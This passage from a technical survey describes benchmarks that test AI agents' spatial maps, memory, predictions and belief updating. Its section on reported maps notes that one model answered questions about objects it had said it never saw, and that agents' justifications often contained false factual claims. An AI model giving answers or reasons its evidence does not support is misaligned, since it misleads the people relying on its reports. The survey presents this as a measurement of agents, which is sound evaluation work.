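People who saw the views from the shortest route scored 82.5%, so the best models now answer such questions about as well as people when both are given the evidence. These models still score 12 to 32 points lower when they have to gather it themselves. The two random-walk columns show how much of this loss is due to memory. GPT-6.1 Terra appears to explore worse than a random walk, but it scores 17 points higher than a random walk with the same limited memory. A comparison between active and passive agents should therefore give both the same memory, so that forgetting isn't mistaken for poor exploration.

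### Whether the written map is the agent's belief

An agent's reported map is most useful if it shows the belief the agent acts on. Zhang and colleagues ran three checks on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to test whether their reported maps do this.

First, they supplied the true map before asking the questions, and accuracy rose to about 95% with both text and pictures. So a correct map in this format contains nearly all the information needed to answer the questions, and the models can use it. Most of their errors without it therefore come from exploring, seeing or combining observations, rather than from reading a map. The result doesn't show that the models consult a map of their own when nobody supplies one.

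Second, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to write out their own map before answering, and accuracy fell slightly. They infer that the models' internal beliefs are richer than the maps they write down. This is possible, but everything a model observed is still in its context window, so it could also answer each question by looking up the relevant observations, without ever assembling them into a map. It would then write a map only because the tester asked for one, and mistakes in that map could mislead its answers, so this explanation also predicts a small drop.

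Third, they compared each map's quality with the model's score on questions about the same flat. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.47 for text and 0.57 and 0.65 for pictures, so map quality statistically accounts for between about 17% and 42% of the variation in scores (the square of each correlation). This makes the maps useful for diagnosis. But if a model never enters the bedroom, both its map and its answers will suffer, even if the answers do not depend on the map. Zhang and colleagues accept that the correlation does not establish a cause, and call the map a proxy. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work goes further, presenting map reports as a way to find out "do you actually understand the space?"

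The newer studies give mixed evidence on whether an agent's reported map agrees with its answers. In *Seeking in Space*, the two agreed. When the tester asked GPT-6.1 Terra for a map, it correctly located 91.4% of the objects it had seen that were still in its context window, but only 14.6% of those that had dropped out. Similarly, it declined to answer 71% of the questions whose evidence had dropped out, and scored 89% on the rest.

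Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, noted in 37% of episodes that it had never seen an object and then answered the question about that object anyway. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that this was rational, because their scoring gave nothing for declining an answerable question. In these episodes, the model's notes were a better guide to what it knew than its answers. A tester can include questions about objects that are not in the scene and report separately how often the agent declines them. Opus declined none of these questions, and Terra declined 84%.

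Asking for a map can also change what the agent does next, because the map stays in the conversation it reads. La Malfa and colleagues avoided this by copying the conversation every ten steps, asking for the map in the copy, and discarding the copy. Asking repeatedly also let them distinguish objects a model never wrote down from objects it wrote down and later dropped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote down 55% of the objects it saw and kept 76% of those to the end.

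La Malfa and colleagues describe the dropped objects as forgotten, but the images of them stayed in the model's context window. The model may simply have written a shorter list the second time. Asking directly about one of the missing objects would help distinguish these two cases, and a tester should do so before concluding that an agent has forgotten something.

Agents can also report their reasons, which seem to be less reliable than their maps. The models had to justify their choice of room. When they kept notes, between 23% and 40% of the checkable factual claims in their justifications were false. Gemini 4 Argon made the best maps but gave the least accurate justifications.

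The most direct way to find out whether an agent uses a written map is to change the map. La Malfa and colleagues did this at the final decision, in a version of the test where a program stored the map and showed it to the model at every step. They swapped the name of the room the model had chosen with that of another room, and left the objects, doors and image unchanged. Closed models such as GPT-6 Sol switched to the room that now had the chosen name in 22% of runs, compared with 5% when they got the original prompt again. For open models, the figures were 33% and 9%. So the written map affects the decision, but often through a room's name rather than what the model had recorded there. Gemini 4 Argon showed no such effect.

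### Whether having a map helps

If a model reasons with maps, giving it a good one should help, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did benefit. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MindCube*, found the opposite with a much smaller model. Their benchmark shows a few photographs of a place from different positions and asks about things that are out of view, such as what would be on your left if you stood at the third viewpoint and turned. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on 1,050 of these questions:

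| What the model received and did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs, direct answer | 37.8% |
| True map, direct answer | 32.0% |
| Photographs, reasoning in words | 40.5% |
| Photographs, own map, then reasoning | 41.3% |
| True map, then reasoning | 41.4% |

Without written reasoning, the model did about as well with a correct map as random guessing, which scores about 32%. Supplying the true map therefore tests both whether the agent lacked a correct map and whether it can read one. If the agent scores low even with the true map, the test provides little evidence about the agent's own map.

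The model scored less than one percentage point higher, or about nine questions, when it wrote its own map before reasoning than when it only reasoned. The maps it wrote were also mostly wrong. After Wang and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 examples of correct maps and reasoning, it scored 57.8%, and reinforcement learning raised that to 61.3%. They report that drawing a map and then reasoning over it added 5.1 points, so most of the improvement apparently came from practice on this kind of question. This fits what Brown and colleagues found when they trained a model on questions from VSI-Bench's templates.

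*MAP* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether maps help agents act. The agents explored a text-based household and wrote down where things were and what one could do with them before starting the task. With the same total number of steps, the success rate of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, rose from 58.5% to 71.5%. Deleting the layout from the model's notes lowered success to 56.6%, while deleting the list of possible actions instead lowered it to 62.3%.

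These deletions are good evidence that the agent uses what it wrote. The larger Qwen3-32B lost only four points without the layout, either because it needed the layout less or because it could work it out again. Liu, Ye and colleagues also asked agents questions that they had to answer from the written map alone. This is a useful control for any map report, because the agent can't fill gaps in the map by going back to its observations. But it tests only the written notes, and many different internal states could produce good notes.

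### Asking for the outcome of an action

A map leaves out the effects of actions, so a tester can also ask the agent to predict them.

*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) presents a large multiple-choice test of this kind, built from six simulators. The model is given a scene and an action, such as a robot arm pushing a block to the left, and has to pick the picture that shows the result. The wrong pictures are also real results from the simulator, showing either the same scene after a different action or the same action from a different starting scene. A model that ignores the action or the starting scene therefore can't rely on picking the most natural-looking picture.

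Performance varied widely across tasks and simulators. In one simulator, Qwen2-VL, the best of the main group of models, was right 95% of the time about what happens when the robot drops an object, but it was close to random on pushing. In another simulator, it was right about dropping only 59% of the time. On questions that required chaining several movements through a house, no model in this group scored above 44%, while people scored 90%. Stronger models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, reached 81% to 85% on a driving task where people scored 98%.

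Gao and colleagues also checked whether the models failed because they misread the starting picture. Counting only the questions where a model had described the starting scene correctly changed accuracy by about four points at most across the models and tasks they checked, so most of the errors seem to lie in the prediction. The models' judgements of different properties also interfered with one another. For example, they tended to judge that blue objects moved faster than green ones.

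*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested longer sequences by asking models to put events in order. Suppose a robot opens the fridge, takes out the milk and puts it on the table. In the *forward* task, the model sees the first picture and the three actions in the correct order, and has to sort three shuffled pictures to match. In the *inverse* task, the model sees the pictures in order and has to sort the shuffled actions. The benchmark has 8,972 questions from 29 simulated household activities, with sequences of 3 to 10 pictures. A program accepts any order consistent with the information given.

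A model gets full credit under *task accuracy* only if the whole order is right. That is a severe standard for a sequence of ten pictures, since nine shuffled pictures have 362,880 possible orders, and many models almost never met it. *Pairwise accuracy* gives credit for each neighbouring pair that fits:

| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Forward, 3 pictures | Forward, 10 pictures | Inverse, 3 pictures | Inverse, 10 pictures |
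|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 46.9 | 86.3 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1 | 37.0 | 87.9 | 56.6 |
| People | 93.6 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 96.3 |

People did equally well at every length, while the models got steadily worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forward task is harder for the models because it requires them to imagine what the robot will see. But the model is given all the pictures, so it can match the actions to differences between them, such as the milk being in the robot's hand in one and on the table in another, without predicting anything. A good score would show that a model can link actions to their effects on a scene, which is part of having a world model. A stricter test of prediction would ask for the next picture, or a description of it, before showing the options.

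An agent may make correct predictions without using them to choose its actions. To check whether predictions affect actions, a tester could ask agents what will happen if they push a certain door, then see whether those that expect it to stay shut choose another route.

### Questioning written memory

Agents that work in one place for days rely on written notes or a searchable store of past events. Testers can ask an agent about these memories much as they ask about its map, but first they have to decide what the agent could have known.

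*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 30 text-based worlds. The agents first carried out tasks such as fetching an object from a locked chest, then took a quiz on where things were, how the rooms connected, which key fitted which lock and what was open or locked. If an agent had never entered the kitchen, the correct answer to a question about the apple there was that it could not know.

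Task success was a poor guide to quiz scores. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of tasks and got 50% of the quiz right, while the open model Qwen3-32B completed 34% and got 59% right. The rule for unseen evidence may explain part of this, since an agent that explores less faces more questions whose right answer is "unknown". A fairer comparison would report those questions separately. Most of the memory systems did no better than keeping the full history of the episode. With the model GLM-4.6, for example, the full history scored 52% on the quiz, and a popular memory system called Mem0 scored 46%.

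*WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) follows a simulated household robot over several days and asks about the current state, states that later events overwrote, and changes the robot did not see. In one example, Bob's weekend coffee routine is set for 08:30. One night Bob sets the timer to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot corrects it to 07:00. When asked what time Bob had set by mistake, an agent using Mem0 answered 08:30. It had retrieved information about the coffee timer, but from the wrong event.

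Mem0 found at least one record from a relevant session for 82% of the questions, but it retrieved only 38% of the specific events needed to answer. A tester should therefore score retrieval and answers separately, and check whether the system retrieved the exact event that changed the state.

Zhang, Su and colleagues built their own system, ObsMem, which stores what the robot saw separately from what somebody told it. If Bob says the laptop is on the sofa, the robot records this as a report, not an observation. ObsMem also marks a fact as uncertain if it might have changed while the robot was away. The system retrieved 54% of the necessary events and gave the best answers overall. It also did best when the robot had to write a plan that respected remembered facts, such as which containers were open, although that test had only 21 cases.

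## Changing the world and testing whether the agent updates

A robot that can draw an accurate plan of a flat may keep using that plan after somebody rearranges the furniture. To find out whether an agent revises its world model, a tester has to change the environment after the agent has learned it. The agent must keep its memory through the change, or it will have no earlier model to revise.

### One change and three scores

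Suppose the robot has explored the three-room flat and seen the mug on the bedroom shelf. The test has four steps:

1. Record what the agent believes before the change, for example by asking it for a map. If it never knew where the mug was, it has no old belief to correct.
2. Change one thing while the agent is elsewhere, such as moving the mug to the kitchen table. Leave everything else alone, including the agent's memory.
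3. Let the agent explore or work, and note when it first has evidence of the change in view.
4. Score three things separately: whether it *detects* the change, whether its *revised belief* is correct, and whether its *new plans* suit the changed flat.

The robot might notice that the shelf is empty but not know where the mug went. It might write "mug on kitchen table" in its notes and still drive to the bedroom the next morning. It might also fetch the mug by searching every room each time, which doesn't require revising its world model.

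Two control runs make the scores easier to interpret. Running the same robot in an unchanged flat shows how often it reports changes that did not happen. Running a copy with its memory erased shows how much it can do from the current view alone.

Liu and colleagues ran a version of this test on the MAP agents, which write down a household's layout before they start work. They moved the target object at a random point during a task, then recorded the success rate, the number of further steps, and whether the agent looked anywhere else. The last measure counts any trip to another location after the move, including one the agent would have made anyway, so it has to be compared with the unchanged run.

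### What to change

Different changes test different parts of a world model:

| Change | Example in the flat | What the agent has to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | Slide the sofa two metres along the wall | The position of one object, without disturbing the rest of the map |
| Connections | Lock the door between hall and bedroom | Which rooms it can pass between, and so its routes |
| Dynamics | Rehang a door so that it opens by pulling | What an action does |
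| Object identity | Swap the contents of two identical boxes | Which object is which, although the layout is the same |
| Reward | Make deliveries to the bedroom worth less | Which goal to pursue, although the flat itself is the same |

Tolman's blocked mazes and the taxi models' detours both changed the connections between places. But a robot that meets a locked door can turn round and try another without remembering that the first was locked. To test whether the robot has updated its world model, the tester should send it to the bedroom again later and see whether it goes through the kitchen from the start.

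Changes to dynamics are the hardest to see. *GLOVE* (2026) weakens the engine of a simulated car that has to climb a hill but keeps the observations and available actions the same, so the agent can discover the change only by driving.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can detect this kind of change. The agent explores one of 43 small grid worlds with no goal, restarting as often as it likes. It then enters a version of that world in which the rules change, and must report when events first depart from the old rules. Separate tasks in the same worlds test planning and the prediction of hidden parts of the grid. Across the benchmark, 517 people did much better than five frontier models. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in exploration and belief updating. The agents learn what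 kind of test to expect before they explore, so the results do not show whether they would notice a change unprompted.

### Moving four objects in Theory of Space

*Theory of Space* also tested whether multimodal models revised their beliefs when the flats they had explored and mapped changed. Zhang and colleagues borrowed the idea from the *false-belief* tests of developmental psychology, in which an object moves while somebody is not looking. After a model finished exploring, they moved or turned four of the twelve objects. The model kept the full history of its first exploration and had to explore again to find out what had changed.

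They scored how well the model identified the changed objects, how accurate its map of those objects became, and how many steps it took after the last changed object had come into view. They also measured *belief inertia*, the tendency of a revised belief to stay close to the old one. For an object that moved, let $b^{old}$ be the position on the agent's map before the change, $b^{new}$ the position on its map after exploring again, and $g^{new}$ the object's true new position. Then

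$$v=b^{old}-g^{new},\qquad e=b^{new}-g^{new}$$

$$s^{pos}=\frac{e\cdot v}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert+\epsilon}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b^{new}-b^{old}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the agent's remaining error and the direction of its old belief. It is close to 1 if the error points back to the old position and close to −1 if it points directly away. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The second factor shrinks as the new belief moves away from the old one. The noise scale $\sigma$ is the agent's typical error on objects that did not move.

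Suppose the robot's map had the mug at (0,0), the mug is now at (4,0), and the revised map has it at (1,0). Then $v=(-4,0)$ and $e=(-3,0)$, which point the same way, so the cosine is 1. The belief has moved by one unit, so with $\sigma=1$ the second factor is $e^{-1/2}$, and the inertia is about 0.61. If the revised map had the mug at (3,0) instead, the inertia would be about 0.01.

For an object that turned, the score is much cruder. It is 1 if the agent reports the same facing direction as before and 0 if it reports a different one.

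| Measure (% except steps) | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, pictures | Gemini 3 Pro, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | 6.9 | 7.8 | 13.1 | 10.3 |
| Steps after last changed object seen | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Moves identified (F1) | 98.4 | 98.8 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
| Turns identified (F1) | 97.9 | 98.7 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| Revised position correct | 69.7 | 72.9 | 42.9 | 63.1 |
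| Revised facing correct | 89.5 | 91.8 | 16.7 | 30.3 |
| Inertia, position | 12.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| Inertia, facing | 5.5 | 7.9 | 68.9 | 51.1 |

With text, both models found nearly every change and stopped soon after seeing the last one. With pictures, they missed most of the turns and kept exploring for several steps after they had seen everything they needed.

### Inertia or poor perception

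Zhang and colleagues conclude that models working from pictures persist in their old beliefs despite new visual evidence. The facing scores are weak support for this because they measure only whether an answer stayed the same. A model that cannot tell which way a lamp faces and always writes "north" would score 100% for inertia without having any belief about the lamp, and one that guessed at random among the four directions would score 25%.

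Poor perception seems to explain much of the result. Both models were bad at judging from a picture which way an object faces, and before anything changed, their finished maps had only 20.2% (GPT-5.2) and 32.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) of facings right. After the change, they had 16.7% and 30.3% right for the changed objects, which is hardly lower. If the models had the old facings right and kept them, their accuracy should have dropped sharply.

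The inertia scores for position are better evidence because they depend on the direction of the error, but they also rise with noise. Zhang and colleagues expect an agent with unbiased errors to score about zero. But suppose an agent with $\sigma=1$ places a mug one unit too close to its old position half the time and one unit too far the other half. Its average score is less than 0.01 if the mug has moved four units but about 0.30 if it has moved two, because the formula gives much more weight to errors near the old position. The models placed objects less accurately from pictures than from text, so part of the difference in positional inertia may come from noise.

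To separate the two explanations, a tester could show the new pictures to a copy of the model that has no memory of the first exploration, and count inertia only for objects that this copy judges correctly. If the model with the memory still gives the old answer for those objects, poor perception cannot be the reason.

Another way to exclude poor perception is to use text. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents that carry out household tasks in a text-only simulator and sometimes ignore what they have just read. One agent read that there was a knife on the table and then set off to look for a knife. To measure an agent's belief, the experimenters added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key is in the box, and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the history,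 so they subtracted the same difference for the question with no history:

$$\beta(h,q)=\big[\ell_{yes}(h,q)-\ell_{no}(h,q)\big]-\big[\ell_{yes}(\emptyset,q)-\ell_{no}(\emptyset,q)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for a word, $h$ is the history and $q$ is the question. If "yes" scores 1.5 higher than "no" with the history and 2.0 higher without it, the history has shifted the agent towards "no".

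Wang and colleagues applied this to 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored an observation. Before its last action, the agent had no strong belief about the fact in question. After acting but before reading the result, it had formed a strong, wrong expectation. Reading the result weakened that expectation slightly but did not reverse it. When the experimenters added a true description of the environment to the history, the agent's belief became correct and its success rate rose.

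So belief inertia occurs even without pictures. However, these cases were all failures, so we can't tell from them how common it is, and the wrong belief was an expectation about the agent's own action rather than an old map. The added description may also have helped with other parts of the task. Wang and colleagues then had agents write down what they expected, compare it with what they observed, and update a written belief before acting. On unfamiliar tasks in the same simulator, this raised the success rate of a small model trained by reinforcement learning from 70.8% to 79.1%. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2 improved only from 47.6% to 49.8% when it already reasoned before each action.

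### Detecting an error and still acting on it

In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) score detection and action separately on the same changed environments. Their agent crosses a frozen lake of 64 squares, some of them holes. It has a written memory with one entry per square, such as "safe" for the square at (2,5). The experimenters then turn some safe squares into holes and some holes into safe squares, always leaving a route to the goal. The agent sees the whole current lake at every step, as text or as a picture, so it never needs the memory to find its way.

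In the detection test, the model has to mark which entries are out of date. With text, the larger models had average F1 scores above 0.88. With pictures of the same lakes, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but GLM-5.1 fell to 0.067.

In the main setting of the navigation test, where the lake was described in text and about 14% of the memory entries were wrong, GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) fell into a hole in 28.0% of runs with no memory and 74.4% with the uncorrected memory. When it first checked the entries in small batches and deleted those it judged out of date, it fell into a hole in 31.6% of runs.

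GPT-4o was one of the models that could find the wrong entries in text when asked, but it still walked into holes in plain view when nobody asked it to check. A tester who scored only detection would have missed this failure, and one who scored only deaths might have concluded that the model could not recognise the conflict.

Deleting the wrong entries did not make the memory useful, since the agent still died slightly more often than the agent with no memory. Supplying perfect labels for the out-of-date entries did not significantly reduce deaths any further, so the remaining deaths probably came from choosing poor actions. A corrected memory should help more in a building where the robot sees one room at a time.

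### Matched environments in MapShift

Most benchmarks test an agent in the environment it has just explored. An agent that never revises its beliefs loses little there, because its old beliefs are still true. *MapShift* (Sinha, 2026) measures how much these benchmarks miss, using pairs of environments that match except for one controlled change. An agent explores the base version with no task, then has to plan, answer questions and adapt in the changed one. The changes affect distances, connections, dynamics or the meaning of objects and places, each at several levels of severity. Automatic checks confirm that the intended change took place and that every task is still solvable.

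Because the pairs match, a tester can compare the advantage of updating beliefs with and without a change to the environment. The advantage was 0.102 in the unchanged environment, 0.304 (about three times as large) after a change to the connections, and 0.724 (about seven times as large) after a change of meaning. On some planning tasks the ranking of the systems reversed, so a tester who used only the unchanged environment would have chosen the wrong system as the best.

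These figures come from what Sinha calls a "deterministic mechanism diagnostic", which apparently compares fixed procedures that update their beliefs with ones that do not. They show that the benchmark can distinguish between the two, which is reasonable to establish first. The factors of three and seven were not measured on trained robots or language models, so they should not be taken as estimates for real agents.

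### Local Change Adaptation

MapShift leaves out changes in reward, which an older test from reinforcement learning covers. In reinforcement learning, agents learn from numerical rewards. A *model-based* agent learns what its actions lead to and plans with that knowledge, while a *model-free* agent learns directly how good each action tends to be. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to tell the two apart by their behaviour. The test checks whether an agent that learns of a reward change in one place alters its behaviour everywhere else.

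In terms of the flat, suppose the robot earns 4 points for reaching the bedroom and 2 for reaching the kitchen. Each run ends when it reaches either. The test has three phases:

1. The robot trains all over the flat until it has learned the task. From the hall, it goes to the bedroom.
2. The bedroom's reward drops to 1. The robot now starts every run just inside a one-way passage to the bedroom, so it learns about the lower reward but sees nothing of the rest of the flat.
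3. The robot trains all over the flat again. The tester regularly stops the training and starts the robot in the hall to see which way it goes.

A robot that plans with an accurate model should head for the kitchen as soon as phase 3 begins, even though it has not been in the hall since the reward changed. A model-free robot still stores a high value for the turn towards the bedroom and has to relearn that value through experience.

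The score adds up how long the agent keeps getting this wrong:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(1-f_i)\,\Delta_{train}$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of test runs in which the agent reaches the better goal in time, and $\Delta_{train}$ is the number of training steps between tests. Suppose tests are 1,000 steps apart, and the robot succeeds in 20% of runs at the first test, 60% at the second and 100% from then on. Its regret is $(0.8+0.4)\times1000=1200$.

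van Seijen and colleagues first tried the test on simple agents in a small grid. The table compares their regret when they learn the new task from nothing with their regret after the first two phases, in thousands of steps:

| Agent | Learning from nothing | After phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free (Sarsa) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Model-based, full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| Model-based, full planning, irrelevant detail added to its input | 33.0 | 0 |
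| Model-based, minimal planning | 10.3 | 1.7 |

The model-free agent and the model-based agent with the cluttered input learn at about the same speed, and only the local change separates them. The last row shows that an agent with a good model can still adapt imperfectly because it plans too little.

They then tested MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model and had reached state-of-the-art scores on Atari games. On a simple task where a car has to climb a hill, MuZero's best regret was 2.2, compared with 7.3 for a model-free agent. MuZero therefore adapted faster, but it did not immediately apply the new information everywhere.

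### Why agents with models fail the test

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the scoring in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They tested the agent during phase 2 from starting points throughout the environment and checked only whether it came close to the best possible reward. They did not score relearning speed in phase 3 because any competent learner can relearn the task then, so its speed is weak evidence of planning.

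DreamerV2 and PlaNet, two agents with explicit world models learned from images, both failed. Each controlled a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. Wan and colleagues examined the rewards that DreamerV2's model predicted and found two different errors, depending on how the agent stored its experience:

- When it kept all its old experience for training, the model went on overestimating the reward that had dropped. The old data outweighed the new.
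- When the experimenters cleared the old experience at the change, the model learned the lower reward correctly but lost its knowledge of rewards everywhere else. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a network on new data destroys what it learned before.

The arm performed poorly in both cases, so the tester had to look at the model's predictions to see whether it had failed to revise one belief or had lost the others.

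Two simple agents whose models were tables failed in other ways. One updated its estimate of how good a place was only while it was there, so its estimates for the hall never reflected the change. The other predicted two steps ahead instead of one. Such a prediction depends on what the agent usually does at the second step, and this agent had learned its model while always heading for the old goal. Both agents spent most of the time moving back and forth and earning nothing. They scored worse than a model-free agent that had not adapted at all, because that agent still went to the old goal and collected 1 point. A low score after a change therefore does not mean that an agent ignored the change.

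Wan and colleagues did build an agent that passed, using a simpler kind of model in which learning about one situation hardly affects predictions about others. A version with neural networks did not adapt as well. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes solving the storage problem by discarding old experience only from the area that changed.

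A change of reward also leaves a loophole. An agent can store, for every place, how often it expects to visit each other place if it behaves as usual. This is the *successor representation*, and it gives the value of a place $s$ as

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,r(s')$$

where $M(s,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to $s'$, with later visits counting for less, and $r(s')$ is the reward there. As *Reward Bases* explains, an agent that has $M$ can recalculate every value as soon as a reward changes. It does not have to work out the consequences of its actions step by step, and *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows how its choices can look model-based all the same.

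LoCA closes part of this loophole. If the robot has always gone from the hall to the bedroom, the visits it has stored from the hall are to the bedroom and hardly ever to the kitchen. The robot can immediately calculate that its usual route is now worth less, but not that the kitchen would be better.

Changing the connections between states is a stronger check than changing the rewards. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment on people that tests both. Participants learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped, and had to choose between the two first pictures. An agent that relies on stored visit counts can handle swapped rewards, but it chooses wrongly when the final pictures are swapped, because its counts for the first pictures still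 reflect the old endings.

The original LoCA test never changes the effects of actions. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) added two harder versions. In the first, the rewards vary at random around 4 and 2, so a single low reward may be due to chance, and the agent has to judge when it has seen enough evidence to update. The second keeps the random rewards and also changes the effects of actions.

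## Testing agents that carry a separate predictive model

Wan and colleagues worked out why DreamerV2 failed the LoCA test by reading the rewards its explicit world model predicted. Such a diagnosis is much harder when a policy's predictions are only implicit. But an agent with an accurate model can still plan badly, so the tests have to cover both its predictions and the decisions based on them.

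### How an agent plans with a model

Suppose the robot is in the hall and wants the mug in the bedroom. Its planner proposes several sequences of actions, runs each one through the model, and scores the predicted results. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, looks around, and plans again. In symbols, the model $f$ predicts each state from the one before, and the planner looks for the $H$ actions with the lowest cost $C$, such as the predicted distance to the mug:

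$$\hat s_{k+1}=f(\hat s_k,a_k),\qquad \min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} C(\hat s_{t+1},\dots,\hat s_{t+H})$$

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three main kinds of model by what they predict. Dreamer-style agents predict a compact code for the next state. They use imagined rollouts mainly to train a policy, so they can later act without running the model at every step. Video models, including navigation world models, generate the images a robot's camera would record along a path. Joint-embedding models such as V-JEPA 2 predict an abstract description of the future view without generating the image, and a planner can compare that description with one of a goal image.

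Testers often struggle to find out what such a model predicts about a particular object. Of the 163 systems that Wang and colleagues examined, only six let a user query objects' states or physical parameters while the model runs. To learn whether a model predicts that the bedroom door will open, a tester usually has to judge from a generated picture or train a probe on the model's codes.

### One-step error

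The simplest test gives the model a real history and the next action, then compares its prediction with the next real state. The score needs a baseline, because most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next.

In *Modeling What Changes*, Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026) trained two models to predict where boxes end up when a robot pushes them around a table. With five boxes, the model that predicted every box's position from scratch had an average error of 0.319. The other model first predicted which boxes would move and kept the rest where they were, which reduced the error to 0.101. But predicting that nothing would move gave an error of 0.107. On the boxes that did move, the better model's error was 0.426, only slightly below this baseline's 0.446. A tester should therefore give separate scores for the things that change and the things that don't.

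### Error over long predictions

A planner needs predictions several steps ahead, and in a rollout the model has to build each prediction on the last one. Suppose a model gets each step right with a probability of 99%, and one mistake spoils the rest of the rollout. If the errors are independent, the chance that a rollout is still correct after $n$ steps is $0.99^n$:

| Steps | Chance of no error so far |
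|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |

A model's prediction errors are rarely independent. After one mistake, the model predicts from a state that may be unlike anything in its training data, so more mistakes are likely to follow. But if the model is wrong only about one door, rollouts that avoid that door can be perfect. Measuring the error at several rollout lengths is therefore better than calculating it from the one-step score. An agent that replans after every step needs reliable predictions only as far ahead as its planner looks.

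Comparing models with a baseline is just as important here. Thakkar and colleagues tested two models on tables with eight boxes. After 20 steps, the model that predicted every position had an error of 1.170, and the one that first predicted what would move had an error of 0.182. Predicting no movement gave an error of 0.108, so neither model was worth using for a forecast of that length.

The tester also has to decide which errors count. A second model of the flat might render every room as a brown blur but always predict correctly whether a door will open. A comparison of images would rank it far below a model that produces sharp images and is right about doors 99% of the time. But the blurry model is better for choosing a route through many doors, because its predictions about doors are still correct after 50 steps.

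*One Life to Learn* (2025) tests this kind of usefulness directly. It runs two plans in a learned symbolic model, which doesn't generate images, and checks whether the plan that does better in the model also does better in the real environment. It did in all three scenarios, although guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

### Different actions from the same start

A model can predict well along the paths an agent usually takes and badly elsewhere. Planning also depends on those other paths, because the planner has to compare actions the agent has not taken. A tester can check this by saving a state in a simulator, trying several actions from it, and comparing each result with the model's prediction.

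*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) did this with a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. One version of the model learned only from 164 demonstrations. The other also learned from short simulated detours, in which the actions differed randomly from the demonstrated ones.

| Measure | Demonstrations only | With detours |
|---|---|---|
| State error, recorded actions, 15 steps | 0.011 | 0.012 |
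| Error in the block's position, random actions, 10 steps (pixels) | 14.8 | 7.1 |
| Correlation between predicted and true ranking of 256 plans | 0.49 | 0.80 |

Under the recorded actions, the two versions were about equally accurate, but under random actions, the first did slightly worse than a baseline that assumed the agent had done nothing. A tester who used only recorded actions would have missed this difference, which was large in practice. When the agent planned with the first version, the block covered at most 43.8% of the target on average, compared with 78.4% for the second.

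Even the second version greatly overestimated how well its chosen plans would work. It predicted that they would bring the block 10.9 pixels closer to the target, but they brought it only 1.2 pixels closer. Any search over an imperfect model is likely to produce some overestimation, because the plan with the best predicted score is often one whose score is too high. So it is worth measuring the prediction error on the plans the agent selects as well as on a random sample.

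This test needs a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state. With a physical robot, the tester can only put the furniture back and repeat each action several times. Repetition is useful in either case because, according to Wang and colleagues, a common fault of generative models is that they produce different results from the same action at different times.

### Returning to the same place

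If the robot leaves the kitchen and comes back, the model should predict the same kitchen. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LoopNav*, test this in the game Minecraft, with more than 200 hours of recorded walks that end where they began:

1. The agent turns all the way round at a starting point A, then walks to another point B. The model receives this part of the recording.
2. The agent walks back from B to A by the same route. The model receives the actions and has to generate the video.
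3. A program compares the generated return with the recorded one.

A harder version goes from A to B to C and back to A, and scores only the last leg. The test villages differ from the training villages so that a model can't rely on memorised layouts.

Lian and colleagues score the video with a *Scene Graph Consistency Score*. A program outlines the buildings, trees and other objects in both videos and pairs objects of the same kind that appear in roughly the same part of the picture. The score is high when most of the objects have a partner, with larger objects counting for more, and a perfect match scores 1. Small shifts of the picture hardly affect it, but deleting objects or swapping their positions lowers it sharply. The table gives the average over 60 walks from A to B and back:

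| Distance (blocks) | Oasis | DIAMOND | MineWorld | Navigation World Model | WorldMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.308 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.398 | 0.530 |
| 15 | 0.263 | 0.306 | 0.367 | 0.382 | 0.373 |
| 30 | 0.184 | 0.198 | 0.295 | 0.376 | 0.195 |
| 50 | 0.110 | 0.181 | 0.325 | 0.352 | 0.108 |

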